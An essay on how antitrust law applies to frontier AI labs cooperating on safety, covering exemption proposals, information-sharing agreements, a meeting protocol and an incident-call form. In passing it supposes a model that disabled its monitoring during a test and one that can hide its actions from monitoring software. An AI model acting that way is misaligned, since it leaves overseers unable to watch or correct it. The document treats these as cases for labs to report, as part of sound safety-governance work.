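Sharing test methods carries the least risk. Labs that compare ways of measuring whether a model can plan a cyberattack are doing much the same thing as the kidney consortium, and a court would very probably apply the rule of reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts joint safety testing among the voluntary measures that could reduce catastrophic risks. Sharing results requires more care, because rivals can learn from an unreleased model's scores how capable it is and perhaps how soon it could launch. If the labs also agreed not to test more thoroughly than a common standard required, they would repeat the mistake European carmakers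 made with AdBlue.

Sharing information about threats and incidents is riskier, but much of it is probably lawful. The US agencies' policy statement on cyber threats remains in force, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly protects some exchanges between companies. According to Just Security, the act does not cover the newer risks from AI models.

Suppose lab A notices several hundred new accounts sending almost identical questions all night. It could give lab B the accounts' network addresses, a description of the pattern and "hashed" prompts, which are coded versions that let B look for matches without reading the originals. B does not need to know what the accounts paid or which model A will release next. Each lab can then decide for itself which accounts to close. If the labs instead agree to refuse service to a particular company, that company, which may well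 be a competitor, could accuse them of a boycott.

An incident report can also reveal a lab's plans. A warning that "our next model disabled its monitoring during a test last week" is useful to other labs, but it shows them that a new model has reached testing. A convenor could pass on the technical details without the lab's name or the model's status, as it would for a failed drug. But there are so few frontier labs that the others might guess the source.

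Agreements to slow or withhold models carry by far the most antitrust risk. If four labs that could each release a model in March agree to wait until June, customers have fewer choices for three months and no lab has to fear that another will get ahead. A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output and apply the per se rule. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of a similar delay.

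Some precautions fail unless everyone takes them. Just Security gives the example of offering a powerful new model only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese labs cannot distil it. If three American labs have similar models and two restrict access, a Chinese lab can still distil the third lab's model. The same problem arises if a lab wants to let the government examine a model for 90 days before release but fears its rivals will allow only 30.

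| Kind of cooperation | Lower-risk version | Higher-risk version |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Labs publish a shared test for help with biological weapons | Labs compare unreleased models' scores and launch dates |
| Threats and incidents | A lab passes on signs of an attack, and each recipient decides how to respond | Labs agree to cut off a named customer |
| Slowing or withholding models | Each lab sets its own safety conditions for release | Labs agree not to release before a certain date |

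The lower-risk version in the last row still carries some legal risk if a lab announces its conditions and urges rivals to match them, because the *Buist* plaintiffs based their case on such statements.

### Exemption, guidance or neither

The best argument for an exemption is that only Congress can protect companies from private plaintiffs. Just Security, whose contributors helped shape S. 5105, cites the history of cybersecurity. The agencies issued their policy statement on cyber threats in April 2014, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed the statute 20 months later. *Buist* strengthens this argument, because no statement from the FTC or the Justice Department could have prevented the suit. S. 5105 might not have prevented it either. The labs would still have had to prove their purpose in court, possibly after handing over years of internal messages.

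Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. That flexibility matters because a rule written for this year's AI models may soon be out of date.

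Guidance from the antitrust agencies would probably be enough for test methods and for most sharing of threat information. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the agencies in their inquiry into new collaboration guidelines that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Agencies could explain how companies can share a test for biological weapons risks without causing such harm. This would be much harder for an agreement to slow down, because such an agreement is intended to restrict output and innovation.

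*National Society of Professional Engineers* makes that problem worse. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts said the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing a loss of competition against other kinds of benefits, such as safety. The expert added that agencies also lack the expertise to do so, and that if they accepted safety as an excuse, other industries would soon ask them to accept other social goals. The labs could reply that a better safety test improves their products, which benefits competition. That reply works for joint testing, but it is hard to use for a delay, because the purpose of a delay is to release nothing for a while.

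The expert concluded that the agencies should issue guidance. But if judges may not count safety in favour of an agreement to slow down, guidance cannot change that. The Supreme Court wrote in 1978 that an industry which considers competition unsuitable for its special circumstances should take the argument to Congress. Allowing the labs to agree on a slowdown would therefore require a statute, though allowing them only to share tests and warnings probably would not.

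A US statute would not settle the matter abroad. Companies in Europe generally have to judge for themselves whether Article 101's exception covers them, though the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. Constantin's remark that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver is therefore slightly too strong.

Others want neither an exemption nor new guidance. Miller, a practising lawyer, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse. Karpf agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei asked everyone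 to slow down.

The strongest reason for this position is that an agreement binds only the labs that sign it, so a company that stays out can keep going and take the others' customers. A law binds all of them, and elected officials have to defend it in public. One of the Chamber's experts therefore favoured regulation in advance over any change to antitrust law. Amodei has also called for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's second essay on the subject proposes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. If Congress set such a limit, the labs could obey it without agreeing on anything among themselves.

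## A meeting protocol for AI safety collaborations

Frontier labs can compare tests and warn each other of attacks without a new law, but they need rules for these talks, and they already have some. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

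The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the three kinds of information the agreement covers. The first is flaws in models, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The second is threats, such as attempts to break into a lab's systems. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A lab may use what it receives only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security.

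This resembles a drug consortium's project plan, which limits shared data to what the project needs. But the agreement's text does not appear to be public. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of the labs, found the details of the agreement's use unclear. The drug industry's procedures could fill some of the gaps, though not all of those procedures suit AI.

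### How AI labs differ from drug companies

The kidney consortium can learn a lot from compounds that its members abandoned years ago, but an AI lab tests for dangerous abilities mainly on its newest model, often shortly before release. Those abilities can also make the model valuable, because a model that finds security flaws for an attacker can also find them for a paying customer. If lab A reports that its score on a hacking test has risen from 30% to 70%, its rivals learn that its next product will be much better at working with software, and perhaps that the launch is only weeks away. Even asking for harder test questions can reveal this, because a lab needs them when its model can answer the old ones.

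Averaging does little to conceal individual results when so few labs contribute. Five labs would only just meet the old US minimum of five contributors. Suppose a convenor reports that five models averaged 52% on a test, so their scores total 260 points. If four of the models are already on sale, with published scores of 40%, 45%, 45% and 50%, anyone can subtract those 180 points and find that the unreleased fifth model scored 80%. A drug consortium can reduce this problem by recruiting more members, but there are only a handful of frontier labs.

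AI labs also have less time than drug consortia. A consortium can circulate an agenda two weeks ahead because its old compounds aren't changing, but attackers can use a new jailbreak within hours. And a lab can't publish a jailbreak the way a drug company can publish a failed trial, because more attackers would learn it before anyone had fixed the problem.

Finally, a group of labs with a good AI test has no regulator to publicly accept it, as the FDA did with the kidney tests. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the US government's review framework covers, and the government can classify the process for making that decision, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

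In October, the White House created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it will assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and that the FTC's chairman is one of its vice chairs. That assessment may be useful, but checking whether a particular test works is a different task. An article in Lawfare points out that a regulator would struggle to check this anyway, because the details of labs' safety evaluations are proprietary or known only to insiders.

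If nobody outside the labs approves the tests, whatever test the labs agree on may become the standard by default, even if it is too easy. The convenor can reduce this risk by paying independent scientists to review each test and by publishing the methods when it is safe.

### Which procedures transfer

| Procedure | Does it transfer? | What the labs would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral convenor | As it is | Choose one with scientists who can run the tests and security good enough for dangerous material |
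| NCRPA notification | As it is | File for a planned programme of research, and update the filing when members change |
| Business review letter | With changes | Ask for a letter on a standard incident form, because no single incident can wait for a reply |
| Coded samples | With changes | Run tests on a model that anyone can download, since a lab's own model may be recognisable from its answers |
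| Reporting only averages | No | Have the convenor report on the quality of the test and leave out the models' scores |
| Prohibited-topics list | With changes | Replace drug trials and compounds with training plans and unreleased models |
| Agenda two weeks ahead | Planned meetings only | Use the standard form for incidents |
| Opening reminder | As it is | Mention the likeliest slip of the day |
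| Lawyer at sensitive meetings | With changes | Seat an independent AI researcher next to the lawyer, and have a lawyer on call at night |
| Right to stop a discussion | As it is | Give it to everyone present |
| No commercial staff | With changes | Also exclude people who set release dates or plan training |
| Minutes | With changes | Keep dangerous technical details in a separate secure file |
| Containing a leak | Only partly | Rely more on prevention |
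| Expulsion | Hardly | Suspend a lab from test meetings but keep sending it warnings |

Leaks are harder to contain in an AI lab than in a drug company. A toxicologist who hears a rival's trial date can stay out of decisions about a competing heart drug. But the researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities often advise their lab on whether to release it, and they may be the only people qualified to give that advice. If one of them learns that a rival will launch in March, the lab can't easily exclude that person from its own launch decision. A workable attendance rule would admit people who judge whether a model is safe but exclude those who choose its launch date.

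Expelling a lab from a group that shares warnings makes little sense, because attackers can move to whichever lab hasn't heard about a flaw. In its *Progress Update*, the Forum proposes a trial of voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

A business review letter could cover the incident form if the labs requested the letter before they needed it. The drug companies that shared factory capacity during the pandemic got a quick answer partly because they listed exactly what they would exchange. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that Assefi, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, said the department monitors joint work by AI rivals but is open to "creative solutions". Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations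 before deciding whether they were a problem. Attaching a blank form to the request would give officials something specific to evaluate.

### A prohibited-topics list for AI labs

Even advocates of looser rules want to keep some subjects off the table. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) asked the US agencies for safe harbours that cover AI evaluation and warnings about misuse, but thought that sharing future plans on price, output and innovation should remain "highly suspect". For a lab, those plans would include the following:

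- **Release dates**, including the order in which customers or countries will get a model. The date on which safety testing will finish is often a good clue.
- **Prices**, discounts and usage limits. A lab that lets subscribers send fewer messages for the same fee has in effect raised its price.
- **Computing budgets**, such as how many chips a lab has ordered and how it will divide them between training and serving customers. A rival could use these figures to estimate the size of the next model.
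- **Training plans**, including when a training run starts or ends and any unpublished methods or data.
- **Unreleased capabilities**, whether disclosed through a score, a sample answer or a remark that a test has become too easy.
- **Unpublished conditions for release.** A rival that knows which test result would make a lab hold back a model can plan around the delay.

The list should also prohibit agreements to delay or limit a model, refuse a customer, restrict pay or hiring, or test no more thoroughly than other members do.

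A model's release is a better cut-off for sharing information than the information's age. Labs release new models every few months, so a six-month-old test score often belongs to a model already on sale, but a training plan of the same age may describe one that is still secret.

A flat ban on discussing unreleased capabilities would conflict with the Forum's agreement, which covers capabilities of concern. Suppose lab B finds that its next model can hide its actions from monitoring software. The list could let B report this through the convenor and include a way to test for it, but not a score. If the danger isn't urgent, the convenor can wait to share the report until a second lab reports the same behaviour or B releases its model, which makes the source harder to guess.

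The ban on discussing computing budgets needs an exception too. Felstead lists sharing computing power as one way labs could cooperate, partly because it would help smaller labs run safety tests. A lab offering computing power would have to disclose how much it can spare, but not its total. The COVID-19 companies made the same distinction for factory capacity.

### A template for urgent incident calls

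The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between sharing information with other labs, responding to an incident, and reporting it to the authorities. The affected lab leads the response, and the law may require a report. In slides for a US government workshop in May 2026, the Forum said it takes no part in mandatory reporting. A call to rival labs therefore shouldn't delay or replace a report to the government.

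Labs lack a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so it is hard to decide what deserves a call. An unnamed source told Axios that such a scale might have averted export controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). Without one, labs could hold a call when a flaw or attack probably affects another lab and could cause serious harm before the next ordinary meeting. Near misses can go through the Forum's regular channel.

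The labs' lawyers could approve this form in advance:

| Part of the form | What the lab may include | What it must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the call | Why another lab is probably at risk, and why it can't wait | Incidents that affect only the reporting lab |
| Description | What the attacker did and how to recognise it | What the customer pays or plans to buy |
| Models | Names of released models, or "other" | The name, score or stage of an unreleased model |
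| Cause | What the lab knows so far; "unknown" is an acceptable answer | Guesses about rivals' weaknesses |
| Action | Steps already taken and a suggested technical fix | Plans to delay, withdraw or restrict a product |
| People on the call | A security researcher from each lab, the convenor's duty officer and a lawyer | Anyone who sets prices or release dates |
| Record | The form, names, times, questions and answers | Working attack code, which goes in a secure file |

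For example, at 2 a.m. lab A discovers that attackers are using fake legal documents to make its model write working attack code. Its security team fills in the form, and by 2.20 the lawyer on duty has checked that nothing falls outside the approved fields, which doesn't require a new antitrust analysis. The convenor starts the call at 2.30. If no lawyer answers within half an hour, A can send the completed form without holding a call, because people are less likely to disclose something by mistake on a form than in a conversation.

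Lab B may ask, "Are you taking the model offline?" Lab A can reply that it has blocked the pattern it described. It shouldn't add that it will keep the model offline until Friday, because Lab B could match that plan. Each lab then chooses its own response, and the call ends within 30 minutes. Counsel reads the record the next day and follows up on any remark that went beyond the form.

The form allows "unknown" as an answer because a full explanation is usually not possible in the first hours. The Forum warns that reporting deadlines which assume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports. It also recommends that procedures be tested before an emergency, so the labs could rehearse a call twice a year with an invented incident.

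*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from other safety-critical industries and treats the anonymity of reporters as one of the main design choices. An anonymous form would protect lab A's plans, but the other labs often need to ask A questions. The convenor could relay their questions, though that would be somewhat slower.

Labs should also assume that investigators may read the record. Lau and colleagues report that in October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents, as part of a consumer protection investigation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House task force has told one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, to establish incident reporting mechanisms. If these lead to an official form, the labs could use the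 same technical fields in the record.

### Five labs meet for two hours

Suppose five labs want to improve their tests of whether AI models help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The convenor's lawyer attends the whole meeting, and everyone who sets prices, release dates or training plans stays away. The lawyer sorts the proposed agenda as follows.

| Item | Minutes | Who may see what | Who attends | What the minutes record |
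|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why labs get different scores for the same downloadable model | 20 | Everyone sees all the scores | Testing researchers | Scores, likely causes and next steps |
| 2. New questions for the biology test | 25 | Biosecurity staff see half the questions; the convenor keeps the rest | Biosecurity staff | Version number and decisions, without the questions |
| 3. Results for models already on sale | 15 | Everyone sees published results | Testing researchers | The results and their sources |
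| 4. Results for unreleased models | 20 | Only the convenor sees scores | Testing researchers hear the convenor's advice on the questions | Which questions to replace, without scores |
| 5. A jailbreak that all five labs have fixed | 15 | Security staff see the prompt | Security staff | A reference number and the type of flaw |
| 6. The score at which a lab should add safeguards | 15 | Everyone sees the evidence | Testing researchers | The evidence, and that each lab will decide alone |
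| 7. Holding back all new models until every lab passes | 10 | Nobody | Nobody | That counsel removed the item before the meeting |

Item 1 takes the place of the coded samples in a drug study. If five labs run the same test on the same public model and get scores from 35% to 60%, the difference must come from how they run it. One lab may allow the model more attempts. The labs can compare every detail of how they ran the test without learning anything about each other's next product.

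For item 2, the convenor holds back half the questions because a lab could train its model on the ones it sees, deliberately or by accident. The model would then score well without being more capable, or could learn to refuse those exact questions while still answering similar ones.

Item 4 needs the most care. The convenor wants to know whether the questions are still hard enough, but if it drops a set the day after lab C sends in new scores, the other labs may guess that C's model can answer them. To avoid this, the convenor can replace questions in batches on fixed dates and base its decisions on the combined results of released and unreleased models. If C's model is far ahead of every released model, even this may reveal what it can do, so the convenor should wait until C releases the model before replacing those questions.

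The group can recommend a score for item 6, but each lab must remain free to add safeguards earlier. Otherwise, the labs would be promising not to exceed a common standard, as the European carmakers did.

No meeting rule can make item 7 lawful, because the labs would be agreeing to limit what they sell. A good agenda, an attentive lawyer and full minutes would only provide better evidence of that agreement. The Senate bill might protect the agreement if it became law.

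Someone may still bring up slowing down or pausing development. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has written that it would expect to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In a closed meeting, a remark like that could sound like an offer, and "so would we" could sound like an acceptance, so the chair should stop the discussion at the first remark. Each lab can still set its own conditions for release. The labs could also use the time to discuss asking the government for a compulsory waiting period, because American law generally protects joint lobbying, but they must not agree to start waiting in the meantime.

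### Proposals from others

Most published proposals concern which talks the law should allow, but some of them would also help a chair. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, told the agencies in a comment for the Mercatus Center that they should ordinarily judge coordination on safety testing under the rule of reason, with safe harbours where appropriate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes Abbott's list of what would put a collaboration outside a safe harbour:

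- bare agreements on price, output, wages or customers;
- restrictions unrelated to the project;
- rules that exclude others without a technical or investment-based reason;
- exchanges of sensitive information that the project doesn't need.

Counsel could check each agenda item against that list. Item 7 fails because it is an agreement on output, and item 4 would fail if the labs saw each other's scores. Under the third point, the Forum's members might struggle to justify keeping safety warnings from a smaller lab.

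The Competitive Enterprise Institute also wants the agencies to update their 2014 statement on cyber threats. The statement covers technical data such as network addresses, but does not adequately cover jailbreaks and other flaws specific to AI. A lab that sends out the incident form therefore has more official reassurance about sharing an attacker's network address than about sharing the prompt the attacker used.

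Hanley and Rao oppose the labs' request for an exemption, but they accept that safety talks need a structure and offer one as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington". It is sensible to treat any protocol as a stopgap, since meeting rules can't settle how fast AI should develop.

Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, identifies four existing routes to joint safety work, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The five labs could combine two procedures that drug companies have used. They could file an NCRPA notification for their regular test meetings and request a business review letter for the incident form.

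Felstead thinks labs can cooperate more deeply through direct contact than through a convenor, and cites a 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Those models were already public, which removed much of the antitrust risk. If two labs wanted to test each other's models before release, the convenor would need to run the tests so that neither lab saw the other's next product.

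Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave companies early access to an unreleased model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to ProMarket, a website on competition policy, the project has more than 40 participants, including Anthropic's rivals Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic had publicly announced what the model could do, so the participants learned less about its abilities than they would have from a secret test. The arrangement still carries some risk. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes a warning that the coalition could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

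### Cover for collusion or a barrier to sharing

Critics could object that formal rules make collusion look respectable, since the lysine cartel also had a formal association and an agenda. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout complains that AI companies have asked for special treatment, including immunity from laws against collusion. A meeting protocol avoids that complaint because it gives nobody immunity. But labs might cite their careful minutes when they ask Congress for an exemption, and those minutes would not cover what their chief executives discussed outside the meetings.

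The opposite objection is that more rules will discourage useful sharing. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in a 2024 analysis, quoted by Just Security, that without guidance, labs' cautious lawyers would probably not allow much contact between ordinary employees. Small companies have fewer lawyers to ask. In April 2026 the leading labs had begun to share information about distillation but remained unsure what they could lawfully exchange, according to a news report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. A researcher who only suspects a problem may decide that a seven-part form isn't worth filling out.

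For warnings and test methods, the second objection seems stronger. Labs have little to gain by colluding over a jailbreak, and a delayed warning helps attackers. But vague rules deter sharing more than narrow ones do, because a researcher who knows which facts are approved doesn't have to ask about each one. The Forum reports that its members shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks in the agreement's first year, and that this led to safety improvements. This is modest evidence that labs can share information under formal rules, although the Forum was describing its own work and we don't know what its members held back.

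Collusion is a more serious concern when labs discuss how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it. A low common standard could save all of them money, and outsiders would struggle to tell it from an honest scientific judgement. Those discussions justify having a lawyer and an independent scientist present and keeping detailed minutes, even if some researchers find these precautions tiresome. Warnings should need only the form and a quick legal check. The convenor could time the checks, and if lawyers regularly take more than half an hour to approve a warning, the labs should shorten the form.
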